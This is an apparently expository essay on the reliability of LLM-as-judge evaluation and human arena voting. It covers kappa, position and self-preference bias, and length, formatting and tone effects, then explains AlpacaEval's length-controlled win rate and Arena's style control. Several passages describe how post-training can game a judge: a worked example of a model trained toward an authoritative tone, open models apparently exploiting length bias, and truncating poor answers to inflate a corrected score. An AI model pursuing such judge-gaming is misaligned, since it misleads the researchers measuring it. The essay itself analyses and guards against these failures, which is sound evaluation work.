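Zheng and colleagues gave model judges credibility by comparing GPT-4 with human experts, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench answers. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%, respectively.

Percentages like these include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

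$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, ten of them recent frontier or open-weight models, and found raw agreement with MT-Bench's human labels of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because with two equally common labels 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, which their percentages leave out.

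Despite their low kappas, the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. If random agreement with ties is one in three, as Zheng and colleagues assume, 63% agreement between humans is a kappa of about 0.45. The judges have barely exceeded that after three years of better models, which suggests that human disagreement limits scores on this test.

Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with humans on about 70% of decided cases when the two models were evenly matched and on nearly all of them when one was far stronger. Lushtaku and colleagues compared seven general-purpose judges with Arena votes on 20 recent, strong models and found kappas of only 0.11 to 0.17. When the researchers re-annotated 200 battles, their own kappa was only 0.2. Post-training usually compares two versions of one model, so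 these low figures are a better guide than the often-cited 85%.

Rubrics produce more agreement because each question is narrower, though physicians still disagree often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 grading cases. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B's agreement with the same physicians was 0.698, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves. On a rubric for undesirable assistant behaviour, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between judge and humans and 88.9% between humans, from a small sample.

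Some comparisons of this kind make the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooling several people's labels can make a judge appear to match or surpass humans. For example, suppose every rater, human or model, is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, independently of the others. Two humans then agree 68% of the time. The majority of three humans is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with that majority 74% of the time. The judge therefore seems better than a person, although the two are equally accurate.

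A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which people supply the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, which suggests that they valued something different rather than answering at random. A judge that matches experts may therefore be a poor stand-in for a product's ordinary users.

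### Position bias and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured it by showing each of four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had judges compare texts for readability, found the bias mostly on close pairs, where a post-training researcher most needs a verdict.

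Averaging the verdicts from both orders stops position from helping either model, but it can't recover the information lost to position bias. If a judge picks the first answer both times, the pair counts as a tie and doesn't help tell the models apart. Rerunning the judge in the same order doesn't reveal the bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun but favoured one position by 12.5 percentage points. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured one by only 0.2 points, so a researcher can largely avoid the problem by choosing a different judge.

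Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that often picks its own answers may have written better ones. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 give itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, but they had too little data to call this a bias. Pombal and colleagues compared how much a judge overrates its own answers with how much it overrates those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, they used the majority vote of five judges from different model families as the reference. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, and the largest distortion for any model was 10 points.

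Model judges still favor their own work when the criteria are precise. When Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program. It may simply miss a bug for the same reason it wrote the bug. Hiding the models' names doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing who wrote each answer changed this only slightly.

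Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was strongest in pairwise comparison, and that a panel of judges from several companies reduced it but did not eliminate it. Earlier work they cite found that judges also favor models trained on data the judge generated. In post-training, it is common to fine-tune a small model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model is also the judge, some of the measured gain may only reflect its preference for answers that resemble its own.

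### What a high correlation with Arena can miss

Developers of these benchmarks usually validate them by ranking a few dozen existing models and comparing the order with Arena's. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Dubois and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.94 for AlpacaEval on 38 models, and 0.98 after correcting for answer length. Li and colleagues reported 0.93 for Arena-Hard on 20 models, and 0.986 with style control applied to both rankings.

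These correlations can be high even when a judge misorders models of similar strength. If a judge ranks 20 models correctly except that it swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each $d_i^2$ is 1 and $\rho$ is still 0.985. The wide gaps between strong and weak models produce most of the correlation, while a post-training researcher typically needs to compare neighbours. Li and colleagues similarly object that MT-Bench's confidence intervals could separate only 23% of model pairs, even though its correlation with Arena was 0.90.

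The correlation also depends on the judge and the set of models. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Arena-Hard's correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.77, and with Llama-3-70B it fell to 0.71. *SPARD* cites the 98.6% figure for Arena-Hard v2.0, although its judge, requests and baseline differ from those that produced the figure. Lushtaku and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 on their 20 strong models, with very wide margins of error (0.29 to 0.92 for one judge). Their best method for estimating Arena scores from a judge's verdicts was off by an average of 54 points per model, nearly the whole spread of scores in Arena's top 20 in March 2026.

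A better judge and more models would reduce these errors, but validation on existing models would still have a limitation. Suppose 20 models have true qualities of 1, 2, 3, ..., 20. The judge's score is the true quality plus a bonus for sounding authoritative. Nobody has trained the existing models to earn this bonus, so it lies between 0 and 0.9 for all of them. That is too small to change the order, so the judge ranks all 20 correctly, with $\rho = 1$.

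A researcher now trains the model with quality 10 to score higher with the judge. Training makes the model's tone far more authoritative and its answers slightly worse.

| Model | True quality | Bonus for tone | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing model | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Chosen model before training | 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| Chosen model after training | 8.5 | 13.0 | 21.5 |

The judge now ranks the trained model first of 21, though it belongs in 13th place. Its score has doubled while its quality has fallen. Recomputing the correlation with the new model included still gives 0.90, because the other 20 models remain in the right order relative to one another.

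The judge always gave points for tone, but the existing models varied too little in tone for the validation to reveal this bias. To find out whether training has exploited such a flaw, a researcher needs people to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

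## How length and style sway judges and voters

The bonus for an authoritative tone in the last example was hypothetical, but researchers have measured several similar effects. Some rewrite an answer and check whether the verdict changes. Others search past votes for features that winning answers share. Length, formatting and tone matter a great deal in post-training because a model can learn to write more or use more bold text far more easily than it can learn to be right.

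### Padding an answer

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list, had a model restate the items, and added the restatement, which made each answer longer without adding anything new. GPT-3.5 usually preferred the padded version, but GPT-4 rarely did.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports a similar test on newer judges, using 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded one of the two with redundant sentences. In one example, the padded answer works out the price of a pen and then repeats it. The judges were told to ignore length. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the share of verdicts for the altered answer, in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate test on 150 of the questions, in which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote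 the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

| Judge | Padding the less clear answer | Padding the clearer answer | Emotional tone in the clearer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −68 |

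GPT-3.5 rewarded padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalized it. The penalty looks small in the first column mainly because these judges rarely chose the less clear answer even without padding. Lukassen and colleagues count the penalty in the second column as a bias because the padded answer is still correct. But padding also makes an answer less clear, so a careful reader might well switch to the other answer too.

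Judges from 2024 and 2025 were more divided on length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested them with a minimal prompt on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With so few pairs, the two negative results could easily be chance. When the shorter answer was a truncated version that left something out, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

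The two studies used different models and different instructions, so we can't tell whether newer models or the instruction to ignore length explains the difference in their results. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same padding string to answers and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 in much stronger MiniMax models. Researchers who use a small judge to save money should therefore expect padding to affect its judgments more.

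### Formatting and tone in model judges

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Each pair had the same content, once as plain prose and once in markdown, the markup that chat websites turn into headers, lists and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The test didn't separate the effects of lists, headers and bold text.

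People may also find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The margin of error on the human figure could be as large as 18 points, so in this sample only the judges at the upper end of that range clearly favored markdown more than people did.

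Current judges heavily penalize an emotional tone, as the last column of the table shows. One angry rewrite gives the correct total price of two cars, but with a question about whether it has to be spelled out and the phrase "for crying out loud". Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that such rewrites may also make the reasoning harder to follow, and they had no human verdicts for comparison. The questions were also about maths and science, where few readers would want emotion.

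Neither study tested a confident tone or emojis on their own. The closest test was Lukassen and colleagues' use of invented citations, which make an answer seem authoritative. GPT-3.5 rewarded these citations, by 12 points when they were on the worse answer. The 2026 judges marked answers down for them by 14 to 39 points, depending on the judge and the answer. The penalty may be justified, since the sources were fake and some were implausible. Still, the reversal suggests that researchers can't assume newer judges share the biases found in older ones.

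### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ask why longer answers tend to win. They split the quality that a judge perceives in answer $z$ to request $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which barely rises when a text repeats itself. An answer wins if its perceived quality is higher than its opponent's.

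They tested the idea on AlpacaEval, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the answers, supply the baseline and judge between them, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition. In the first experiment they changed desirability while keeping information mass about the same. When they told the model to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic, or to fill its answers with unrelated detail, its win rate fell well below 50%. Asking for relevant or logical answers raised it above 50%. They also repeated the same answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information. The win rate fell below 50%, so length alone did not raise this judge's scores.

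The second experiment changed information mass. Asking for concise answers cut the win rate to 16.0%, and asking for detailed ones raised it to 65.8%. In a further test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers within set word limits:

| Word limit | Average length in words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
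| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

The step from the first row to the second adds 209 words and 51 units of entropy. The step from the fourth row to the fifth adds nearly as many words but only 9 units, which suggests much of the extra text repeats what the answer already contains. The win rate also falls at that step, which Hu and colleagues attribute to lower desirability, since very long answers become less consistent.

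People can share a model judge's preference for detail. Twenty-five researchers and technology professionals compared the same kinds of answers, and gave the concise ones a win rate of 10.8% and the detailed ones 61.6%. They disliked short answers even more than GPT-4 Turbo did. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers brought the model's win rate to 70.2% with the judge and 66.7% with people. The prompt alone added about 20 points, and a post-training researcher could get the same gain just by training a model to behave as if it had received that prompt.

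The equation can't predict a win rate because it adds a probability to an entropy without specifying their relative weights. It also doesn't specify which errors the judge will detect. False details add to information mass, and the judge is supposed to lower desirability to account for them. If the judge misses an error, the false detail raises the answer's perceived quality.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much length contributes to the gains from training by testing the open model TÜLU 2 before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). In the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO lengthened the average answer from 204 to 283 words and raised the win rate by 4.7 points. The gain was 3.2 points when the baseline answers were similar in length to the model's own. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gain was 8.3 points with the usual baseline and 7.0 with the length-matched one.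 Most of the gain remained after length matching in both versions, but part of it depended on longer answers.

### What voters reward

Human voters favour longer answers too. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added length and counts of headers, lists and bold text to Arena's regression, and found that length had by far the largest effect. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives win rates by length from the company's chat application, which occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, which leaves about 13% for ties. If ties count as half, the longer answer's win rate is 73.5%. On Arena's scale that would be a gap of 177 points, about three times the spread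 of Arena's top 20 models in March 2026. These figures are not adjusted for model quality, so part of the gap may come from better models writing more.

Scale AI found that users also preferred richer formatting. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through OpenAI's programming interface and tended to rank low. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, even after the regression accounted for length, formatting and model strength. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Alternatively, a model may answer a particular question better when it spends longer on it.

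The most detailed estimates come from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses 137,293 votes and measures only the text on screen when the user voted. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after accounting for which models wrote the two answers.

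| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The numbers shrink from left to right because the features usually appear together. A long answer tends to have more lists and more bold text, so when a feature enters the regression alone, its estimate also includes some of the others' effects. In the last column, the effect of lists is too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimate for length is +8.3%. Length had the largest estimate until Zilinskas and colleagues added measures of language, some of which fall automatically as a text gets longer. Varied vocabulary had a larger effect than any formatting feature, at +16.8%.

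An 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a win rate of 52.6%, or 18 points on Arena's scale. The 8.3% rise for length gives 52.0%, or 14 points. These effects are modest for a single vote but as large as many of the gains that post-training researchers hope to detect. Some preference datasets show even smaller effects. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and sentiment and politeness had little influence.

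Arena's voters responded to sentiment. Arena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them and enjoy the result. The analysis can't rule out that positive answers were better in other ways.

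This differs sharply from how current judges treat emotional answers in maths and science. The settings are too different to call it a contradiction, but the comparison shows why a judge checked only on technical questions might misjudge what people like in casual conversation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are.

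### Surge AI's re-grading of Arena votes

Surge AI re-graded 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters skim answers for a couple of seconds and reward length, formatting and emojis over accuracy. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters do poor work.

In two of its examples, voters chose an answer with a plain factual error. One equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The other placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer had the scene right. So a false answer can win even when the truth is easy to look up, but we can't tell from hand-picked examples how often this happens.

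Surge's 52% disagreement rate doesn't establish that voters got 52% of their choices wrong, because it is about what one would expect from close comparisons. When Lushtaku and colleagues re-annotated Arena battles, they got a kappa of 0.2, which means 53% disagreement if chance agreement is one in three.

### When a preference for style is a bias

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias as a tendency to favour longer answers whose quality is comparable or lower, so preferring a longer answer that is better doesn't count as bias.

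Suppose someone asks how to remove mould from bathroom tiles. The short answer is to apply diluted bleach, wait ten minutes and rinse. A longer answer adds a warning not to mix bleach with other cleaners, because some mixtures give off toxic gas. The warning raises both information mass and desirability, so a judge is right to prefer the longer answer. A correction that removed all credit for length would penalize the warning along with any padding.

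Suppose the longer answer has no warning, but gives the three steps, rewords them, and then summarizes them. Its information mass is about the same as the short answer's, and its desirability is lower because the reader has to go through the same instructions three times, so a judge that prefers it has a length bias.

Both longer answers could have the same number of words, so counting words wouldn't distinguish them. Many real answers also contain both useful material and padding, such as a useful warning on the first page and a needless summary on the second.

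The same reasoning applies to formatting. Numbered steps help someone following instructions but don't suit a letter of condolence. Compar:IA's voters seem to make this distinction to some extent. Zilinskas and colleagues found that code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. They sorted requests by task only roughly, so the exact figures are uncertain.

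Whether a preference counts as a bias also depends on the purpose of the score. A liking for bold text is relevant if a company wants to know which assistant people enjoy using, but it introduces error if the company wants to know which one gives sound advice. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a comparison of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to be rated lower on the qualities most important for safety.

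### Three explanations for the length effect

Longer answers may win because they contain more information, because readers and judges treat length as a sign of quality, or because better models happen to write more. All three can be true at once, but they have different consequences for a researcher who trains a model to write longer answers.

The third explanation, that stronger models simply write more, is the easiest to test, because the length effect should then disappear when both answers come from the same model. Chen and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. When different models answered the same request, an answer one standard deviation longer than average received 5.6 more points, after adjusting for each model's general popularity. Between two answers from the same model, the difference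 was 1.8 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second comes from later in the conversations, but the length effect clearly didn't vanish. Compar:IA's data show something similar for formatting. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 29.1% before controlling for which model wrote each answer, and by 11.0% afterward. Differences between models explain a good part of these effects, but not all of them.

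If length matters because it carries information, extra words should help most when an answer is short, and padding shouldn't help at all. The evidence fits this fairly well. In Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by only 6.3% among longer ones. The typical PRISM answer had only 57 words, so there was often something useful to add. About 24% of PRISM participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, compared with 7% who asked for a shorter one. GPT-4 Turbo also disfavored an answer pasted three times, which is consistent with padding not helping.

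There is also evidence that people use length and formatting as shortcuts for judging quality. PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual, although longer answers are not necessarily more accurate. On Compar:IA, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after one exchange and by 7.4% when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work, but users decide when to continue, so the drop may instead reflect differences in who votes later or what they ask for.

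Model judges seem to use a related shortcut, favoring the more informative answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers about images. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When it was wrong in half the cases, their accuracy fell to just above chance. The higher accuracy had depended on informative answers usually being correct.

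A post-training researcher compares two versions of one model, so differences between models mostly don't matter. If the new version writes longer answers and wins more often, it may have learned to include things readers need, or only to look thorough. The researcher can't tell which from past votes, because the longer answers differ from the shorter ones in content as well as length. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas randomly vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. The same experiment would work on a newly trained model. An editor would remove the repetition and extra formatting from its answers while keeping every fact and warning, and judges or voters would compare the edited answers with the old version's.

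## Length-controlled win rates and style control

Leaderboards correct for length or formatting by adjusting scores, because editing a model's answers and collecting new verdicts on them takes time. They fit a regression to existing verdicts, estimate how much an answer gains from being longer or more heavily formatted, and remove that gain from each model's result. AlpacaEval does this for length, and Arena does it for both length and formatting.

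### AlpacaEval's regression

Dubois and colleagues ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In their regression, the judge's verdict depends on which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, and how hard the request is for the baseline. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and request $x$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the model's answer is

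$$q = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{difficulty}}\Big)$$

where $\operatorname{logistic}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The model term works as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across requests, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer three standard deviations longer gains hardly more than one that is two standard deviations longer. In the difficulty term, $\gamma_x$ is higher on requests where the baseline is easier to beat. This term isn't a correction. It accounts for variation between requests, which makes the other estimates more precise.

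The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A baseline compared with itself scores exactly 50%, because every term is zero. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so a score of 60% becomes 40%.

Dubois and colleagues first fit all the models on the leaderboard together, more than 120 with 805 requests each, holding $\psi_m-\psi_b$ at one. They keep only the difficulty values $\gamma_x$ from this fit. They then estimate $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model from the judge's verdicts on that model, using cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting. Because the second step treats each model alone, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. Scoring a new model takes no judge calls beyond the 805 that produced its raw win rate.

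The last step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all $N$ requests:

$$\text{win rate}^{LC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \operatorname{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

In an invented example, a model's answers are 200 words longer than the baseline's on half of the requests and equally long on the other half. The standard deviation of the length difference is then 100 words, so the length feature is $\tanh 2 = 0.964$ for the longer answers and 0 for the rest. The fit gives $\theta_m-\theta_b = -0.085$ and $\phi_m = 1.125$, and the difficulty term is +0.5 for half of the requests in each group and −0.5 for the other half.

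| Requests (a quarter each) | Length term | Difficulty term | Predicted win rate | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length, baseline weak | 0 | +0.5 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Equal length, baseline strong | 0 | −0.5 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 200 words longer, baseline weak | 1.085 | +0.5 | 81.8% | 60.2% |
| 200 words longer, baseline strong | 1.085 | −0.5 | 62.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | | | 60.0% | 48.0% |

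The model wins 60% of its comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 48%, which puts it slightly behind the baseline. In this simple case, 48% is also the win rate on requests where both answers had the same length. Real data contain few such pairs, so the regression has to estimate the rate from how verdicts change as the length difference grows.

### How well the length correction works

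The length correction raised the judge's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value was 0.07, so the gain could plausibly be due to chance. Arena's voters also liked long answers, and its ranking at the time did not correct for length. If removing the whole length effect from the judge's scores still brought them closer to that ranking, the judge had probably favored length more than the voters did.

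A second test measured how much a model's score changes when it is told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. In the table, each arrow goes from the raw win rate to the length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Told to be concise | Standard prompt | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
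| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the average score, fell from 25% to 10%. But in percentage points, some models' ranges shrank much less. Claude 2.1's went from 15.2 points to 12.1, and the older GPT-4's from 13.8 to 12.2. Anyone who trained Claude 2.1 to write at length by default could still have reported a 5-point gain after the correction. Part of that gain might be deserved, since a shorter answer can leave out something useful.

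The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places. Closed models generally moved up, while several of those that fell most were open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

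A length correction can itself be gamed. If a developer cuts every poor answer to a few characters and leaves the good ones intact, bad results coincide with short answers, so the regression attributes the losses to shortness and removes them. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a weak penalty on $\phi_m$, so that the fit accounts for poor results through the model term first. The penalty lowered the score to 12.2%, still over three times the raw win rate, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

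They also compared their method with two simpler ones. A length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for requests where the model's answer is longer and one for requests where it is shorter. A length-normalized win rate is the win rate divided by a function of the average length difference.

| Measure | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
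| Correlation with Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Variation across the three prompts | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by cutting poor answers | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

A length-normalized score is harder to game by truncating responses, but it is no longer a win rate, and a baseline compared with itself may not score 50%.

Arena-Hard v2.0 now has a length feature that can change the apparent result of a training experiment. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, a 2026 paper on keeping answers short during reinforcement learning, reports that turning the feature on lowered its best Qwen3-4B model's score on the hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30. Versions trained by other methods scored 14.07, 16.60 and 16.93 with it on. With 500 requests, a score near 17% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the best model's lead over the two closest versions could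 be noise.

### Style control on Arena

Li and colleagues brought the same idea to human votes in August 2024, after people had asked why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked above Claude. For every vote they count the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in each answer, and turn each count $f$ into a relative difference:

$$z = \frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

$z$ is then rescaled to a common unit so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing the length difference by the total length gives 0.02 for 520 tokens against 500, but 0.33 for 40 against 20. AlpacaEval's feature would treat these two gaps as equal because it uses the absolute difference.

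The four differences enter the Bradley–Terry regression with one coefficient each:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Arena estimates the strengths $\theta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together, then ranks models by $\theta$ alone. Since each model has its own strength, the style coefficients depend mainly on how the votes between two models change when one of them happens to write more, or format more, than it usually does. An early copy of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives the fitted values. (LMSYS is the research group that ran Arena before it became a company.)

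| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is one standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal opponent's wins 56% of the time, an advantage of 43 points on Arena's scale. A model whose answers were typically half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' would therefore lose about 22 points under the correction. An extra standard deviation of lists adds only about 5 points. As with Compar:IA, the formatting coefficients are larger when the regression omits length, here by a factor of about two to four.

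The correction moved some models a long way. The table gives their overall ranks under each version.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

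Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the formatting control than from the length control, so its plain presentation seems to have hurt it more than its brevity did. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a July 2025 release of 140,000 conversations, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

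Other arenas control for additional features. Scale AI also controls for how long an answer took to load. When it applied all its controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, mostly because of the length control, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. *MedArena* (2026), an arena where clinicians vote on medical answers, also controls for whether an answer contains citations.

### Tone, emojis and the default leaderboard

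In April 2025 Arena's researchers added an emoji count and their five categories of tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives the coefficients of the enlarged regression:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.014 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
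| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

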